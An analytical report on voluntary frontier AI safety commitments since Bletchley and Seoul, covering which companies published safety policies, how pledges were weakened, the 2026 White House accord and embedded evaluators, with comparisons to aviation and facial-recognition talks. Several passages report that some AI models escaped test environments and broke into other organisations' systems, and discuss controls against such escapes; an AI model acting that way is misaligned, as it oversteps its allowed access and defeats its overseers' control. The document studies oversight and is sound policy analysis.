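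At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 29 governments signed a declaration on working together to understand AI risks. The declaration also called for more transparency from developers. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers made more specific promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later.

The signatories promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest pledge, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each developer also had to publish a frontier safety policy, a plan for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the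 deadline as the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summit's scientific report, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said governments would eventually have to back it with regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

China signed the Bletchley declaration but not the one that governments issued in Seoul. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the developers' commitments, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. Later in 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, made similar promises at home. Several of the Seoul signatories were startups that train their own models, such as Mistral and Cohere. The commitments did not include civil society groups or startups that only build products on other firms' models.

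Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the policies, which makes it possible to date each company's first one:

| Period | Companies that published a first policy |
|---|---|
| Before the commitments of 21 May 2024 | Anthropic (19 September 2023), OpenAI (18 December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) |
| The next six weeks | Naver (17 June), Magic (2 July) |
| 3 July 2024 to 2 February 2025 | None |
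| 3 to 11 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft), Cohere |
| After the deadline | Nvidia (17 February 2025) |

Eleven of the 20 signatories therefore met the deadline, and Nvidia missed it by six days. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluation organisation METR, shows that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. The other six had published nothing: Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

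Zhu still counted twelve policies in September 2026, 19 months after the deadline. Eight of the 20 signatories had therefore broken their promise to publish one, although publishing a document is about the easiest promise for a company to keep and for outsiders to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) confirms that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published a policy by that summer.

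### What the policies contain

A typical policy names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or automating AI research. It says when the company will test for them and which protections it will add if a model comes close. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use the model | 12 |
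| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The signatories had promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not control. Only six of the twelve policies included conditions for halting both development and release: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's policy had no conditions for halting either.

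Even when a company's safety policy sets conditions for action, it often leaves the company free not to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. The paper scored the policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

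Those scores would look harsh for any young industry, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, so it is fairer to compare the companies with each other. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices.

### What the publication dates show

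Companies might have published these policies for several reasons, and each would lead us to expect different dates:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Companies would have published anyway | Dates unrelated to summits, and policies from developers that did not sign | Fits the earliest policies, but DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign, have none |
| Companies copied one another | Similar documents spreading gradually | The documents are similar, but half of them appeared within nine days |
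| The Seoul deadline | A rush just before 11 February 2025, among signatories | Six companies published in the last nine days, but eight signatories never did |
| Laws in the EU and California | First policies around August 2025 or January 2026 | All twelve first policies came earlier, but several later documents fit these dates |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies predate the Seoul commitments by months, so the commitments cannot explain them. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted it that September, before the Bletchley summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the Seoul commitments drew on the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies thus influenced governments first, and the governments then asked other companies to adopt similar policies. Google DeepMind published its policy four days before the commitments, so the approaching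 summit may have affected the date.

Magic's policy may not have resulted from the Seoul summit either. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that Britain added the later signatories to its official list on 7 February 2025, when Magic's policy was already seven months old.

The rush in February 2025 is very hard to explain without the deadline. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because Microsoft and Amazon could hardly have written and approved their policies in the few days after Meta published its own. Companies did know that they would probably need such a document eventually, since the EU's AI Act was already law and a draft of its code called for a similar one. That gave them a reason to start work, but not to finish in the second week of February, almost six months before the legal duties began.

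The deadline therefore probably led about six companies to publish when they did. One industry interviewee had told Leibowicz that voluntary commitments do not motivate any action. That seems too pessimistic for a promise with a fixed date and a result that anyone can look up. But there is much less evidence about whether companies follow the policies they publish. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and Meta have put most of their policies into practice and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are still doing so. For Anthropic, at least, this is based on the company's own answers to a survey.

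Laws explain the companies' later documents better than meetings with governments do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic issued a separate compliance document on 19 December 2025, and xAI released a new version of its policy two days before the act took effect.

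Legal requirements can also lead a company to weaken a voluntary promise. In February 2026, Microsoft changed its commitment to review its policy from at least every six months to at least every twelve. It wrote in its list of changes that this was to "align with regulatory obligations". The EU's code requires a review every twelve months, so Microsoft's earlier commitment had exceeded the requirement.

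### Promises that companies weakened

Anthropic made the best-known retreat on 24 February 2026, when it replaced binding promises in its policy with industry-wide recommendations that it did not commit to following on its own. One recommendation was to consider pausing development and deployment. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, but readers can check its finding by comparing the old and new texts.

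The change makes sense if Anthropic believes that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. But it is hard to reconcile with the pledge Anthropic signed in Seoul, which made no exception for competition. Anthropic could reply that the pledge let each company set its own thresholds, so it hasn't broken the pledge unless a model crosses one. That may be correct, but it also shows that the pledge required little of the companies that signed it.

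Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive policy versions from seven companies, commitment by commitment. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. Two examples show what this meant in practice:

- Meta's old policy said that it would not release a model with a "high" risk. The new one allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower.
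- Google DeepMind had defined one dangerous level of AI research ability partly by an example, a doubling of the pace of progress in 2020 to 2024. It removed the number, and its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

The 75 percent figure excludes 173 new commitments. If we count those as improvements, slightly less than half of all changes weakened the policies. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments and weakened only 11. But a simple count gives a new reporting duty the same weight as a promise not to release a dangerous model, so we cannot tell from it whether a policy became safer overall.

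Companies were also more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. In their own accounts, they did not clearly identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones. Zhu did the coding with help from Claude, Anthropic's model, and no second person checked it independently. Two other Claude models reached similar results on a sample, which is somewhat reassuring, although all the models used Zhu's definitions.

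There is no sign that California's law caused companies to suddenly weaken their commitments. The law could have encouraged vaguer promises, because a company can now be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But weakening made up 78 percent of changes to existing commitments in revisions before the law took effect and 72 percent afterwards. There were too few revisions for that difference to mean much.

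A company can weaken its policy and still act carefully. In April 2026, two months after dropping its unilateral promise, Anthropic strictly limited the release of Mythos because of its hacking abilities. It later released a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, citing national security, a faster halt than any of the voluntary commitments had produced.

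### What governments gained

The summits also changed what governments did. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley meeting. Several companies agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly. Governments meeting in Seoul agreed to expand an international network of such institutes. The network held a working meeting in November 2024 that produced shared principles for assessing risk.

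These are changes in practice, and the case that talks caused them is fairly strong, because a public institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access, and the two have to agree on terms. Private negotiations between an institute and a single company probably mattered more than the summits.

Of the 16 White House signatories, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to such testing in the United States by the end of 2024. The access lasts only while the companies consent, and the American institute, now called CAISI, has little money to use it.

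Voluntary promises also left gaps in incident reporting. In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would work towards sharing information on risks. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, it said that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. California's law now gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

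### The White House talks of 2026

After Anthropic's warning about Mythos, the Trump administration took more interest in safety testing. An executive order in June set up voluntary government reviews of AI models, and the White House invited developers to a meeting on 4 August to discuss the details. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) reported that some of the benchmarks would stay confidential. In the weeks before the meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

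On 29 September, President Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies, who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement to self-regulate that is only "morally binding". A new task force manages the government's relationship with the companies. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had adopted its charter.

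The task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists what the companies agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models.
- By the same date, announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
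- By 31 January 2027, have minimum standards for those controls in place.
- By the same date, aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance with the accord.

These promises are easier to check than those of 2023 because they are more specific and have dates. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be both specific and open to public verification, but none of the four requires the auditor or the board committee to publish its findings. A company could therefore meet every deadline without outsiders learning whether its models had become safer.

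Austin's main objection is that a few executives and officials are making these decisions in private, with no political accountability. The list of companies at the December meeting includes no startups or civil society groups, which supports part of this objection. Startups may later have to meet standards that only their largest competitors helped to write. Austin also cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. An external auditor is a step in that direction, so excluding the public did not always lead to outcomes it opposed. But people who were not at the meeting had no chance to ask who would choose the auditor or see the results.

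The companies were also under threat during the talks, which makes it harder to tell what effect the talks themselves had. Trump had warned the companies that he would use criminal and regulatory powers against them if they tried to slow AI development. The morning after the signing, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission revealed an investigation into several signatories, and Trump appointed him to the task force days later. If the companies now add safeguards, they may be keeping their word, trying to please investigators, or both.

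The accord approves regular meetings between the companies to set safety standards. Austin compares this approval to a soft exemption from competition law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also creating a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reports. They modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin points out that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, but the new authority has no such supervisor. Without one, the companies that fund it could weaken standards that became inconvenient.

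### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have already given outsiders more access than an ordinary audit would. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

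OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators is the clearest voluntary change in practice of 2026, because outsiders can now see things that a company would never put in a public report. Comparing these evaluators to bank examiners overstates their independence, since the two companies chose them and agreed the terms with them, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

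Anthropic's announcement came 16 days after the accord. The White House talks may have affected the timing, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. METR had already carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and the idea of embedding evaluators was circulating by September, when *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) appeared. The escapes that summer had also given both companies a strong reason to reassure the public.

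The 31 December deadline is a better test of the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators before they agreed to the accord, and Google and Meta had at least worked with METR. Nvidia and SpaceX do not appear among METR's partners in those pilots, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence in mid-2026 that xAI had a meaningful safety team. If SpaceX hires a credible auditor by the deadline and gives it real access, the talks will deserve more credit for that than for anything Anthropic or OpenAI has done.

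## Tests with comparison groups, and results from other industries

If SpaceX hires a credible auditor by the end of December, it might have done so even without the White House talks. To test for this, researchers compare participants with a control group of similar people or organisations that did not take part. The comparison works best when participants are chosen at random, because otherwise they may have been keener from the start.

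No published study seems to have tested a mixed workshop on AI safety in this way. But researchers have questioned people before and after other AI events. In environmental policy, they have compared hundreds of decisions, some made by officials almost alone and others jointly with outsiders.

### Opinions before and after AI events

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

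About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 chose the same range as before.

The size of the change depended on how much people already knew. Those who had heard a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, those who knew a moderate amount by 10, and those who had heard a great deal by only 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. Most guests at a mixed workshop know the subject well, so an organiser should expect changes closer to 3 points than to 12.

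Chance is an unlikely explanation, since 29 of the 35 changes were in the same direction. But people answered the second survey about an hour after the first, having just listened to a speaker who wanted them to worry more, and some may have answered out of politeness. They also rated their prior knowledge only after the event, which may have changed how expert they felt. Nobody surveyed them again a month later, so the change may have faded.

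Reading seems to have even less effect on specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts before and after they read short texts on AI safety. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

Less is known about simulations, which several workshops use. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) covers 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments or technology companies that are racing to build advanced AI. The paper draws on facilitators' observations and leaves the game's effect on players to later work. Facilitators can't see whether officials who play the game act differently at work afterward.

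Governments sometimes let researchers assign officials to groups at random. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists describe trials in advance, includes a plan to divide Sri Lankan officials into two groups of about 30 and give one group access to an AI platform for policy work. Organisers of an oversubscribed workshop could similarly draw lots for the last places and survey everyone who applied.

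Finding enough people would be difficult. With 30 in each group, a trial has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, which would be a big change of opinion for one day's discussion. Detecting an effect of 0.2 with the same chance would take nearly 400 people in each group, so several organisers would have to ask the same questions and combine the answers. Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) argue in *What works to promote research-policy engagement?* that anyone who brings researchers and policymakers together should use the existing evidence about what works and add to it, but few organisers of AI workshops have done so.

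### A workshop inside a startup

One study, *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), tracked what participants did after a workshop at a startup that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. The company has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products do not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future ones did. No officials took part, so this was not a mixed workshop.

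Simon Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, first reduced the relevant parts of the Act to 14 requirements in six areas, such as data governance and human oversight. At the workshop, the developers split into three groups and took two areas each. They wrote down what they already did, suggested ways to meet each requirement, and then discussed priorities together. The researchers surveyed the developers before and after the workshop, and tracked what the company did about three of the requirements.

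The developers found that the company already met some requirements and that others matched improvements they wanted to make anyway. They saw the rest as paperwork. They prioritized requirements that helped users or made their own work easier, and regarded those meant for outside verification as box-ticking. This is a problem for AI governance because audits and inspections depend on the records these developers saw little point in keeping. An official at the workshop could have explained how regulators use these records.

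One small company is not much evidence, and this one already held two international certificates for its management of security and AI. Jarvers was responsible for the success of the process he was studying, although an outsider helped run the workshop and his co-author did not work for the company. A second startup that received the same 14 requirements without a workshop would have made a useful comparison.

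In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision. In Open Loop, a programme run by Meta, AI companies try out draft rules and report on how they worked. Both have an advantage over the surveys in which startups predicted what the AI Act would cost them, because the companies actually attempt the task. But Meta has to follow many of the rules that such a programme might test, so it has a stake in which difficulties legislators hear about.

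Researchers can also easily overrate a sandbox. If a regulator admits the most promising applicants, those firms will probably do better than the rest even if the sandbox doesn't help them. It would be fairer to compare them with firms that narrowly missed a place or had to wait for one. Researchers would also need to measure whether the products became safer, since a startup can attract more investors without fixing its product's flaws.

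### What 305 environmental decisions show

Kochskämper's *Understanding Learning in Water Governance* (2021) includes a study that she wrote with Nicolas Jager, Jens Newig and Edward Challies. They compared 305 public decisions on matters such as land use, wildlife and where to put waste plants. Ansell and Gash looked only at collaborative cases, but this sample also includes ordinary administrative decisions in which outsiders had little say, so the researchers could test whether participation goes with better results.

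Jager and colleagues searched for published case studies from Western democracies and found more than 2,000 cases. They kept the 639 with enough detail and drew 305 of them at random. Three people read each case separately and scored three aspects of participation from 0 to 4:

- how well the participants represented the interests of the wider public
- how much information passed to, from and among the participants
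- how far the participants could determine the decision

The readers also scored how much each decision was meant to help the environment, from −4 (the worst case) through 0 (business as usual) to 4 (the best that anyone could have achieved with the knowledge of the time). They then scored how far the authorities carried out each decision and how far people complied with it.

The table gives the main results. Each figure is how many standard deviations the second item rises when the first rises by one standard deviation, with the other factors in the model held constant. "Agreement" combines trust, shared norms, settled conflicts and solutions that benefit everyone.

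| When this was higher | This was also higher | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' power over the decision | Environmental standard of the decision | 0.32 |
| Communication | Agreement among participants | 0.32 |
| Participants' power over the decision | Agreement among participants | 0.29 |
| Agreement among participants | Environmental standard of the decision | 0.21 |
| Agreement among participants | Acceptance of the decision | 0.51 |
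| Acceptance of the decision | Implementation | 0.22 |

A link of 0.32 between power and the environmental standard amounts to about 0.4 points on the scale from −4 to 4. This difference is meaningful because the average decision scored only 0.85.

The links to implementation are much weaker. Communication is associated with agreement, agreement with acceptance, and acceptance with implementation, but the product of the three figures is less than 0.04. The whole model explains only 8 percent of the variation in implementation. This may be partly because the original case studies often included little about what happened after the decision. Still, the pattern suggests that discussion leads to agreement much more easily than to a change in practice.

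A companion study, *Learning in participatory environmental governance* (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2019), is more discouraging for organisers who report that their participants learned a lot. It used 307 cases from the same database and measured learning in three ways: whether participants reasoned together, whether they gained knowledge and skills, and whether new knowledge was used in the decision. None of the three was significantly linked to stronger environmental decisions after the researchers controlled for the process and its setting, but participants' power, trust and willingness to cooperate all were.

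Learning may still be useful. Before those adjustments, decisions tended to be stronger where participants had reasoned together. But learning may simply be common in processes that produce good decisions for other reasons.

In the same study, professional facilitation and structured ways of collecting what people know were associated with more learning of all three kinds. Once the researchers accounted for these methods, more communication was associated with less new knowledge in the decision. Organisers with a fixed budget should therefore probably prioritise a good facilitator over a second day.

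Newig and colleagues also found no significant effect from a wider range of interests or sectors among participants. This fits poorly with Krishna and Morgan's case for consulting experts with opposing biases, although a diversity score does not measure whether participants disagreed on the specific question or knew the facts. The result is a reason not to assume that a meeting will work because its participants are varied.

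None of this proves that sharing power caused the better decisions. An agency that already wants to protect a river may be more willing to let others help decide how, though this can't fully explain the link, which remains after adjusting for agencies' goals. Published cases may also be unusual, since scholars prefer to write about interesting ones.

For AI, who receives the power matters most. Newig, Challies and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Environmental Performance of Participatory and Collaborative Governance* that opening up a decision can strengthen or weaken the environmental side, depending on who takes part. They distinguish an open process, which anyone may join, from an inclusive one, in which organisers seek out people who would otherwise be missing.

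The drafting of the EU's code was mostly open in this sense. Power over the decision is the feature most strongly linked to good environmental results, and most AI workshops give participants none. But giving that power to a group of large developers could easily produce a weaker safety rule.

### How the airlines did it

Supporters of cooperation between companies and government often point to aviation. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in 1997, brings together American airlines, aircraft manufacturers, unions and government agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry. Its original goal was to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80 percent in ten years.

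The team set up some joint groups to analyse particular kinds of accident and others to carry out the remedies. According to *Safer Skies*, an article from the American pilots' union ALPA, the targets included collisions in the air and on runways, and "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) describes how the participants, without waiting for crashes, studied incidents and errors that the industry had once thought too minor to matter. Airline employees supplied some of this information through voluntary reporting programmes.

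FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* says that the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The Flight Safety Foundation had put the fall at 73 percent. The gap is larger than it looks, because the remaining risk would be 17 percent of the original by the FAA's figure and 27 percent by the foundation's. The two figures may cover different years, and fatal crashes are so rare that adding or dropping a single year can change the result.

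It is uncertain how much of the 83 percent was due to the team. NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, attributes it to the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Aviation professionals elsewhere were adopting similar methods at the time, so other countries make a poor control group. The most favourable accounts also come from the team's own member organisations.

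The team very likely made a real contribution to the improvement, because it chose specific types of accident and specific remedies, and its members could build those remedies into aircraft, training and procedures. Nobody can say whether that contribution was a fifth of the improvement or most of it. Researchers could narrow the range by checking whether the types of accident the team worked on declined faster than the others.

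Although the team is a voluntary partnership, the FAA expects each airline to consider the risks that the team identifies, and FAA inspectors check whether it has. If it has not, an inspector can arrange closer surveillance of the airline.

The arrangement has also lasted. In 2010 the team began working towards a further 50 percent cut by 2025, and *CAST Safety Enhancements* reports that the team has since become part of a broader body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team.

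### When one side profits from what the other opposes

American talks on facial recognition went very differently. In February 2014, NTIA, the agency that later consulted on open AI models, began bringing companies and privacy groups together to write a voluntary code of conduct. The privacy groups walked out on 16 June 2015. The law firm Hunton lists nine of them, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). In a joint statement published by EFF (2015), they pointed out that a face is much harder to replace than a password or a credit card number.

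The groups had asked for what they considered a bare minimum, that people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies using facial recognition to track them and identify them by name. According to the statement quoted by Biometric Update, they could not get agreement even on that. They added that existing state law conflicted with the companies' position that they never need permission to identify someone this way.

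The Consumer Federation of America's explanation, in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (Grant, 2015), was that companies had no incentive to accept anything that might constrain their business. NTIA disagreed that the talks had failed. Its spokesperson said in Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks* that the talks had made good progress, partly because of the privacy groups' contributions, and the agency intended to continue without those groups.

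Grant was speaking for one side, but her explanation fits the circumstances. The code would have been voluntary, and NTIA is an advisory agency that could not threaten to write a stricter one. Without an agreement, the companies could carry on as before in most of the country. The privacy groups could only leave, as Access Now left the Partnership on AI five years later.

Many longer-lasting bodies have also disappointed campaigners. MSI Integrity, a non-profit, spent a decade examining 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and other groups jointly set standards that affect human rights. All were more formal than a workshop. According to MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), each had a governing body drawn from several sectors, an international standard, and a way to assure the public that members complied, such as monitoring or a complaints procedure.

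MSI Integrity concluded of multi-stakeholder initiatives that "this grand experiment has failed". In the summary quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*, it found that the initiatives were not effective at holding companies accountable, protecting people from abuses or helping victims obtain a remedy. It still thought they could be important places for learning, dialogue and building trust. In a response, Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued against giving up on them so quickly.

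The review gives better evidence of what the initiatives lacked than of their effects, because it did not compare their members with similar companies that never joined. Abuses might have been worse without the initiatives. But if bodies with written standards and complaints procedures struggled to protect people, a two-day AI workshop with neither is unlikely to succeed. The review's more favourable conclusions are close to what workshop organisers usually promise.

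### What carries over to AI

Aviation and facial recognition are only two cases, and they differ in too many ways for anyone to tell which difference mattered. Four of the differences have plausible counterparts in AI.

Airlines gain nothing from a crash, and a rival's crash can frighten their own passengers. AI developers share a similar interest in preventing some accidents, such as the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026. They have much less in common with their critics on copyright or surveillance, where a company may profit from what others call a harm. A workshop on escapes could reasonably copy the aviation team, but one on surveillance would be more like the facial recognition talks, and its organisers should expect to need a law.

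The aviation team also had a measure that everyone accepted. People agree on whether an aircraft crashed, even if they dispute the cause, and airlines know how many flights they operate. AI companies can count incidents, but outsiders seldom know how many test runs or hours of use the incidents came from. A company that reports twenty incidents may be careless, or it may be looking harder than its rivals. A first agreement could cover one narrow measure, such as escapes per thousand test runs, defined the same way for every company. It would not cover discrimination or misinformation, so people who work on those harms would need other measures.

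Measuring near misses matters even more in AI than in aviation. Airlines learned much of what they know about safety from crashes, but people who fear losing control of AI think the first real disaster could be too late to learn from. Companies would have to tell one another about minor failures, and their lawyers may resist. Aviation does this partly by pooling safety data in a shared system, and AI companies could do the same through a public body that removes names before sharing the lessons.

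Repeated contact is the easiest condition to copy. The aviation team has worked together for almost three decades, while many AI workshops are held once, with no follow-up announced. AI also changes faster than aircraft, so a remedy that two companies agree on in January may not suit the models they release in June. A small group that meets every month would handle these changes better than a large annual conference.

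The hardest condition to meet is having a regulator that can act. CAISI cannot send an inspector to a developer that ignores what other developers have learned, but the European Commission now has inspection powers. The EU is therefore the most promising place to try an aviation-style team for AI, with startups included from the beginning.
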